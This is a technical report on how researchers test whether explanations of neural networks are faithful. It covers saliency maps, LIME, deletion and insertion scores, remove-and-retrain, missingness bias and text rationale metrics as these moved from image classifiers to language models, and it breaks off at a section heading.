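# Testing explanations of neural networks: which lessons from image models held for language models

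## Explanations of neural networks and what it means to test them

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets from examples. Engineers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Anyone with access to the finished network can read every weight, but doing so will not explain why the network labeled a particular photograph "wolf".

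An explanation of a neural network describes its computation in a much shorter form, such as a heatmap over the input photograph or a diagram of the internal parts that produced the output. A wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. Researchers who worked on image classifiers encountered this problem mostly between 2015 and 2020, and they built tests to catch wrong explanations. People who study language models have since borrowed those tests, adapted them and, fairly often, reinvented them.

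### Image classifiers and saliency maps

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out to explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it returned 1,000 scores. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $I$. If that score were a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, there would be little left to explain: the size of each weight in $w_c$ would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. But close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

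$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A saliency map shows the size of these derivatives as a heatmap over the picture. A tiny change in the value of a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

A cruder way to get such a map is to cover parts of the image and record how the classifier's output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Both methods produce an attribution, a score for each part of the input that represents how much it contributed to the output. The two can disagree when the classifier's output has levelled off near its maximum, because small changes to the image then barely affect it and the derivatives are close to zero, even at pixels whose removal would change the answer. So before anyone applied the word to language, an "important" part of the input could already mean one where a small change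 affects the output or one whose removal does.

Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects. They drew boxes from the maps and entered them in the localisation contest of ImageNet, a large image-recognition competition. Their error was 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9 percent, which was respectable for a network trained without location labels. The result is evidence that the maps tend to fall on the object, but such a map is a correct explanation only if the network was using the object.

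### Inside a language model

Nearly all the language models discussed here are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, which is roughly as follows. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares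 it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

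To write a paragraph, the model repeats the whole procedure once per token.

Because everything in the residual stream is a sum, the logits split into one term per component. With $x_n$ for the embedding at the last position, and leaving normalization steps aside,

$$z = \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{Attn}\,W_U \;+\; \sum_{\text{blocks}} \text{FFN}\,W_U \;+\; x_n W_U$$

This is convenient, and image researchers mostly did not have it. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, have non-linear steps on their residual stream. The convenience can also lead to overconfidence, because each term gives only the direct contribution of a head or block. A head whose own term is near zero may still supply information that a later head needs.

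Language models differ from image classifiers in two other ways that make their explanations harder to test. Words are discrete, so a test cannot change one slightly the way it can slightly darken a pixel. The output is also a choice among a whole vocabulary, in which several tokens with the same meaning may compete for probability. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common remedy for this second problem, which is to explain why the model gave one token a higher logit than another.

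### Inputs, components and concepts

In an experiment recounted in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), researchers at Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". One can ask how much the word "Dallas" contributed to that answer, which is a question about input features, like the one a saliency map addresses. One can also ask which attention heads and feed-forward blocks produced the answer, or what a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, represents. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed it and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

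Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution to inputs and attribution to components differ mainly in what receives the score. They also include attribution to training examples as a third branch. Covering a patch of an image and overwriting the output of an attention head are both perturbations, and gradients can be used to score both pixels and heads. The argument seems right at the level of technique. If it is, a flaw in how people tested pixel attributions is a reason to look for the same flaw in tests of component attributions.

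Concepts fit this scheme less well. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues let a user specify a concept with example images, then represented it as a direction in the activation space of an image classifier. If $u$ is that direction and $f$ is the output as a function of the activations, the sensitivity of the output to the concept is $\nabla f \cdot u$. A saliency map uses the same calculation with a pixel in place of the direction. But unlike a pixel, a direction has to be interpreted, so someone can be right that it affects the output and still be wrong about which concept it represents.

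### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies most of the vocabulary for testing explanations. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst thing the judge could receive may be an explanation that is convincing but misdescribes the program.

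The best-known illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

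They then explained its mistakes with their own method, LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches, greys out random subsets of them and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each altered picture $z$. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs, using only a few patches and giving altered pictures close to the original more weight $\pi_x(z)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

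Here $z'$ lists which patches are present. For a husky that the classifier had labeled a wolf, the highest-ranked patches showed snow.

Snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf, but it is a roughly accurate explanation of this classifier's decisions. The map that highlights snow is therefore faithful, even though it doesn't match human reasoning. If another method had highlighted the muzzle and ears, its map would have been plausible but unfaithful, and most people would have accepted it and been misled.

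Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. So the students found the snow map convincing as a description of the classifier, although it matched nobody's idea of a wolf. "Plausible" can mean either of these things, and an explanation can be plausible in one sense but not the other. We know the snow map was faithful because Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately made the classifier rely on snow.

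An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the heatmaps would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

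### Why there is no answer key

We can test an ordinary classifier by comparing its predictions with labels, but explanations normally have no labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to say which explanation was correct would not need the explanation. Asking people to judge explanations therefore measures plausibility, or how convincing they find the explanations.

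A model's weights determine everything it does, so a correct explanation exists, but nobody can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Any usable explanation leaves things out, so for any method a determined critic can probably find an input where it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

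Tests of faithfulness are therefore indirect. They check something that ought to be true of a faithful explanation, given some assumption about models. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions under the tests in use by 2020, and did not themselves endorse them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
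- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then not jump about when the input barely changes.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Deleting the parts with the highest scores should then change the output.

None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour may produce it through radically different computations, which contradicts the first. A phrase such as "not bad" in a film review casts doubt on the third.

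*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's own mechanisms. "Light ground means wolf" does well on behavioural faithfulness, but its explanatory faithfulness can't be assessed because it contains no steps.

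Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translate activations into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The published versions recover about 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Šekrst and Geld object that this shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still misdescribe what the activation does. The strongest evidence against this objection comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the text is connected to something the model uses, but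 much weaker evidence that words like "plan" and "belief" are the right ones for it.

### Separate communities

Only some of the image researchers' experience reached the people who study language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Around 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on image classification, and interpretability research within it mostly on saliency maps. Researchers in natural language processing had their own interpretability community, with a dedicated workshop from 2018. They occasionally borrowed saliency methods, but relied more on attention patterns, individual neurons and probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect some property in a model's activations.

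Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. In 2021 he and his collaborators, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. That year, Elhage and colleagues first defined the term explicitly, as reverse engineering the detailed computations of a transformer, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Many of the researchers who followed came from outside language processing, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that language-processing researchers did not read.

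Researchers thus inherited the distrust of saliency maps, but they learned other lessons twice. Language-processing researchers had discovered that a carelessly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and had concluded that probes need baselines and causal checks. Years later, researchers made similar demands of sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting activations into directions. Gradient-based attribution, which the word "mechanistic" had been meant to exclude, came back as a quick way to score components. Some of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for reinvention is complaints on social media, all from one side of the divide, but the parallels in method are easy to verify. The communities have since largely converged, but Barez and colleagues still find that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive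 plausibility rather than rigorous testing, as Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020.

A lesson from work on image models usually combines a warning about how explanations go wrong with a procedure for catching the problem. One may hold up in language models when the other does not. This report gives each lesson one of three verdicts. A lesson *held* if the procedure still works, for the same reason as before, on words or activations instead of pixels. It *held in changed form* if the warning still applies but the original procedure no longer catches the problem, and researchers had to build another. It *failed* if following it in language models leads people to accept bad explanations or reject good ones, and nobody has found a version that does better.

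## Deleting pixels and retraining the model

If a saliency map is faithful, destroying the pixels it ranks highest should change the classifier's output more than destroying other pixels would. A deletion test checks this. It needs a trained classifier, an image, a ranking of the image's pixels or patches by importance, and a rule for replacing the deleted pixels with something else, such as black, grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the original. The test needs a replacement rule because a convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, cannot process a grid of numbers with holes in it. The researcher overwrites the image step by step, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and records the classifier's score for its original answer after each step.

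### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined the test precisely in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They did not want to judge heatmaps by eye, because a good heatmap may highlight blank paper. For instance, a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly in lacking strokes on the left.

They write the ranking as an ordered list of locations, $(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L)$, where $r_1$ has the highest attribution. Deletion starts with the most relevant location and works down the list:

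$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\bigl(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the replacement rule. In their experiments it overwrote a 9 by 9 block of pixels at $r_k$ with values drawn uniformly at random. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the classifier's score $f$ over all steps, averaged again over all images (the angle brackets):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

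Suppose a score starts at 0.9 and three deletions lower it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 0.425. A ranking that put the most important block last, so that the score fell to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.2, would have an AOPC of only 0.25.

An AOPC of 0.425 means little on its own, because destroying almost any part of a picture tends to lower the score. Samek and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure with the blocks in random order and reported every result relative to that control. They tested three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They deleted the first 100 blocks, or 15.7 percent of each picture, and repeated the deletion ten times to average out the random filling.

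Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from the same group, produced the best heatmaps on all three datasets. It divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share. Gradient maps, the kind Simonyan and colleagues had introduced, did much worse. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, they scored below the random ordering. The classifier used there had been trained on MIT Places, and on that dataset its gradient maps beat the random ordering, at least over the first steps.

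Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. They argue that on SUN397 the derivatives describe the classifier's behaviour on inputs for which training had not shaped it properly. This explanation is plausible, and it also raises a question about the test. If unfamiliar but ordinary photographs can make the derivatives misleading, a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise in it may well make the classifier's score misleading too.

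### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the deletion and insertion scores that many later papers report. RISE is an attribution method that dims random parts of an image several thousand times and gives a pixel a high value if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. To compare it with other methods, they set all the pixels to zero, most important first, and plotted the class probability against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve produced by starting from a heavily blurred copy and restoring the original pixels, most important first, and higher is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

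They preferred these scores to comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes around objects. That comparison would lower the score of a faithful map whenever the classifier relies on the background, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

The rules for replacing pixels are harder to defend. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that when they inserted pixels on a plain canvas, an oval region might lead the classifier to answer "balloon". Starting from a blurred canvas reduced this problem. For deletion, however, blurring did too little, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. So they replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, reasoning that the aim was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. But a replacement can fool a classifier without removing any information it needs, as the balloon example shows.

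The two scores also favour different heatmaps. The first steps affect both scores most, and the images in those steps are close to the real photograph for deletion but far from it for insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The original comparison also did not include a random ranking. When *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) added one for insertion, the old method of covering one patch at a time scored below it on three of four classifiers.

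### Damage or lost information

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the whole procedure. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training shapes a classifier's behaviour on images like those in the training set, and gives no assurance about other images.
2. An image with many overwritten pixels is unlike anything in the training set. In other words, it is off-distribution.
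3. The classifier may therefore fail on it because it looks strange, even if the overwritten pixels contained nothing useful.
4. A deletion test records how far the score or the accuracy falls, whatever the cause.

So a fall in performance is not by itself evidence that the deleted pixels mattered. A more neutral fill colour does not solve this, because a network treats a colour as uninformative only if it has learned to. The random ordering helps only if every ranking does about the same damage, and there is no reason to expect that when one ranking removes scattered dots and another a solid block.

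ResNet-50 classifies 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53 percent. A random tenth of the pixels therefore contains enough information to classify most of the images, so missing information cannot explain most of the 76-point fall.

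Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, later looked at which wrong answers a damaged image produces. When half of each picture was blacked out in square patches, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A grid of black squares looks something like a crossword. The patches were meant to represent missing evidence, but they served as evidence for other classes. This seems to me a very direct confirmation of the third premise.

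### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They train a classifier, compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, and replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour. Then they train a new network from random initial weights on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, which now resemble its training data. If its accuracy is low, the reasoning goes, the top-ranked pixels must have been the informative ones.

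They first tried this on artificial data where they knew the right ranking. Each example has 16 features, of which only four are informative:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on the sign of $z$. Only the first four entries of the vector $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain $z$. The nuisance term $\eta$ appears in all 16, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little independent noise. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features at the top. Deleting features in that order from a fitted linear model without retraining it quickly reduced accuracy, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not change until the deletions reached the four informative features, after 75 percent of the features were gone.

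The experiment on photographs covered 18 estimators of pixel importance (counting variants) and three datasets (ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101), with five separately trained networks for each condition. Two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter (which marks edges), did not depend on the classifier. The basic methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up the derivatives along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals while computing the gradient). The experiment also tested three ways of combining 15 maps from noisy copies of the same image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

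| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41% |

Lower accuracy after retraining is better here, so the three basic methods did worse than chance, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than chance. The result drew attention because these methods were in common use. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets, so the result doesn't show that attribution in general had failed.

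The basic maps also failed partly because of how they ranked pixels. They put pixels with negative values at the bottom, even though the output is also sensitive to pixels with strongly negative values. Squaring the values, which ranks pixels by magnitude and ignores sign, was enough to raise the basic methods slightly above chance.

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but it was much less informative because most methods scored about the same. On ImageNet, models retrained on the top tenth of pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared gradients reached 63.25 percent accuracy, compared with 63.60 percent for a random tenth. The same method had looked excellent when it was used to choose which pixels to remove. A random tenth may be hard to beat partly because scattered pixels preserve a rough impression of the whole scene.

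### A different model

An obvious weakness of ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one being explained. One reviewer made this point in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. People use saliency maps to find out how the model they have makes its decisions, but ROAR trains many new models.

The reviewer's example was a digit classifier that relies only on a giveaway mark in the corner of each image. A faithful map highlights the corner. A network retrained without the corner learns to recognize the digit itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. The same would presumably happen with the wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, because a network retrained without the snow could learn what wolves look like.

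The artificial data contain a subtler case of the same problem. The nuisance term is much larger than the signal in the four informative features, so a linear model has to subtract it, and the best linear fit uses the other 12 features to help estimate it. Overwriting those 12 with a constant stops the nuisance term from cancelling, so accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel it using differences among the four informative features alone. The original model therefore did use the 12 "uninformative" features. The plain deletion test detected that dependence, and retraining removed it. A ranking that puts those 12 first gets the order backwards as a guide to which features carry information about the label, but it is much more reasonable as a description of what the original model depends on.

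Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They also acknowledge that ROAR can miss redundant features. If two patches contain the same information and the original network used only one, deleting that patch doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy. They propose deleting features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. This works with 16 features. But in photographs, where a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53 percent accuracy, much of the information is redundant, and I doubt that the removal of the last copy would be as easy to spot.

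### Clues in the shape of the hole

Retraining also gives the new network information that the old one never had. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on that side. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the hole.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, put this in terms of mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask showing which pixels the test removed, and $x'$ the image after filling:

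$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third offsets the second to the extent that the filled image hides the hole. With a single fill colour, the hole is plainly visible, so the third term is close to zero.

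The leak was very large. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

This helps explain a known inconsistency. An attribution method that ranks pixels well should score well whether one deletes the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first, but the scores of eight methods under the two orders were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. When Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deletions much harder to see, the correlation rose to 0.61.

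With this filling, retraining also made little difference. The rankings of methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when they deleted the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they deleted the least relevant first. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time by about 99 percent and let them test the original network again. They named the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, which confines it to images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

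### Rewarding a blur

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a more basic doubt about whether a better score means that a saliency map contains more information about the classifier. Blurring a finished map cannot add such information, since the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a similar smoothing filter improved it in 74. The ROAD score also improved, in 78 of 81 comparisons with blurring and 76 with the other filter.

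Their proof that this can happen needs only two features. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips and let the label be $X_1$. Suppose an attribution marks either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as important, depending on the model, and the test deletes the marked feature. When the attribution marks $X_2$, $X_1$ remains, so a retrained model can still predict the label. An attribution that always marks $X_1$ carries no information about the model, but it gets a perfect score because deleting $X_1$ always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR can thus reward an attribution for reflecting the data rather than the model.

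Some of the gains from blurring may be legitimate, since smoothing a noisy map can put the information it already contains into a better order, much as averaging repeated measurements does. But this does not explain another of the paper's results, on a set of bird photographs called CUB-200. When half of the pixels were removed as randomly scattered dots, a retrained network still reached 71 percent accuracy. When half were removed as a single randomly placed rectangle, which contains no information about the classifier, it reached only 28 percent, and with 90 percent removed that way, 5 percent.

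The best methods in the original ROAR experiments also brought accuracy down to about 5 percent on Birdsnap at the same level of deletion, though the datasets differ, so the comparison is rough. Hooker and colleagues noted that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, and another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether ROAR might favour coarse maps over fine ones. At least part of those methods' success probably comes from the shape of the regions they remove. Scattered random pixels are therefore too easy a control for a map that highlights solid regions, and a fair random baseline should have the same shape as the explanation being tested.

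### Leaving patches out

All of these difficulties arise because deleted pixels have to be replaced with something. Vision transformers, which are transformers applied to images, make it possible to leave out the replacement. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a token labeled with its position, and use attention to process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore deleted patches by dropping their tokens after the position labels had been attached, so the network never received them.

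The "maze" and "crossword" answers went away, and the vision transformer often kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing. When its answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. A repeat of a deletion test then compared four LIME explanations for each network: its own, one from an identical architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at roughly the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the vision transformer, its own explanation had the largest effect, followed by the one from the network trained with a different seed, and the random one had little effect.

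Retraining on images with half the patches missing fixed the deletion test for the ResNet, as Hooker and colleagues would have predicted, but changed almost nothing for the vision transformer. Researchers can therefore skip retraining the transformer and test the model they want to explain.

The benefit comes partly from the architecture and partly from dropping the tokens. Vision transformers handle blacked-out pixels better than ResNets do, but not as well as they handle missing tokens, and the remaining bias can change a prediction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), the prediction of a vision transformer trained on brain scans changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out and the tumor was left visible.

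### The lessons as image researchers left them

Image researchers tested an explanation by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and comparing the effect with that of a random ranking. But the damaged images differ from those the network was trained on, so a fall in accuracy may reflect the damage rather than the importance of the deleted pixels. ROAR therefore retrains the network on damaged images before drawing any conclusion.

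Later work on images has kept the deletion test and the warning. It has less often kept the practice of retraining a new network for every explanation, although *GOAR* still does this and ROAR remains in wide use. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that plain deletion sometimes rates entirely random explanations above ones that match the known answer. They therefore fine-tune the network once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and then never delete more than the network was trained to handle. Because the random masks do not depend on any explanation, their shape cannot leak the class during training, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method.

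To check the procedure, Zheng and colleagues degraded an explanation method by increasing amounts, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. Their scores matched that ranking better than earlier tests did. The fine-tuned network is still a substitute for the original, though presumably a closer one than a network trained from scratch.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network's weights unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, $R(z) = Wz + b$, so that the corrected answer on a damaged image tends to match the original answer on the clean one. In their tests this did about as well as retraining, and sometimes better, which suggests that much of the effect of damaging an image is a simple drift toward particular classes. But they train the correction to match the clean answer even on images missing the decisive patch, where the answer should change. A linear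 map from a few class scores has limited ability to hide such changes, so this may not matter much in practice, but one would want to check before relying on the corrected scores.

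## Deleting words from a text

Researchers in natural language processing adopted the deletion test from image work with few changes, removing words instead of overwriting pixels. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave the test the form that most later papers use. Their benchmark collects seven datasets of texts, such as film reviews to label positive or negative, in which human annotators have marked the passages that support each label. They use the term "rationale" for a set of words offered as an explanation.

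### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. ERASER scores the rationale in two ways:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the model receives the text without the rationale, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency measures the drop when the model receives only the rationale, and a small drop is good. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread because a lower score means a more sufficient rationale. Some later papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign so that higher is better.

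Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "A wonderful film with a superb cast" a 0.95 probability of being positive. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| wonderful, superb | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| film, cast | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

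"Superb" alone is enough for the classifier to reach its answer, so its sufficiency is excellent. Removing it barely changes the classifier's output, because "wonderful" remains. Only comprehensiveness shows that the first rationale is incomplete. The negative value in the second row means that the classifier is slightly more confident when given only the two adjectives than when given the whole sentence.

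A rationale that contains the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of zero, so comparisons make sense only between rationales of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues either fix the size at the average length of the human rationales or take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the drops. The second method applies the AOPC of Samek and colleagues to text. Unlike ROAR, the test doesn't retrain the model.

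They also kept the random control. On film reviews, rankings from LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. Deleting words gives the test little to measure when the model has learned little. On reports of clinical trials, where the classifier was poor, LIME scored 0.006 on comprehensiveness and random rankings scored −0.001.

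### A word has no neutral value

A pixel can be replaced with grey, but a vocabulary has no obvious equivalent, because every entry either means something or has a technical function, such as marking the end of a text. Deleting the word avoids the need for a filler, but it moves every later word one place to the left, and a transformer uses the position of each token. Deletion can also leave bad grammar. Without "cast", the example ends "with a superb".

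Deleting a word sometimes leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Suppose a classifier gives "The film is not good" a probability of 0.95 of being negative. Without "not", the text becomes "The film is good", and the probability falls to, say, 0.03. The comprehensiveness of "not" is then 0.92. If the deletion had only removed evidence and left the classifier undecided at 0.5, the score would have been 0.45. The model does depend on "not", so a high score is correct, but about half of it comes from the other words, which now state the opposite opinion. Sufficiency has a similar problem, because "good" alone suggests a positive review and "not" alone suggests very little. Neither word explains the answer without the other, which violates the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently.

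*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives a real example from a negative film review. The decisive phrase is "very little positive", but several attribution methods highlight "positive" without the words before it. The deletion curve for such a phrase may not fall steadily. Deleting "very little" makes the review look favourable, and then deleting "positive" can make the original negative answer more likely again.

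Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add a smaller difficulty. A tokenizer might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and deleting "un" turns a complaint into praise. An attribution method scores the three pieces separately, so a researcher who wants a score for the whole word has to choose a way to combine their scores and delete the pieces together. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sentences instead, because a token is ambiguous outside a complete statement. This usually keeps "not" together with "good", but the explanation doesn't show which word in the sentence mattered.

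### Points between words

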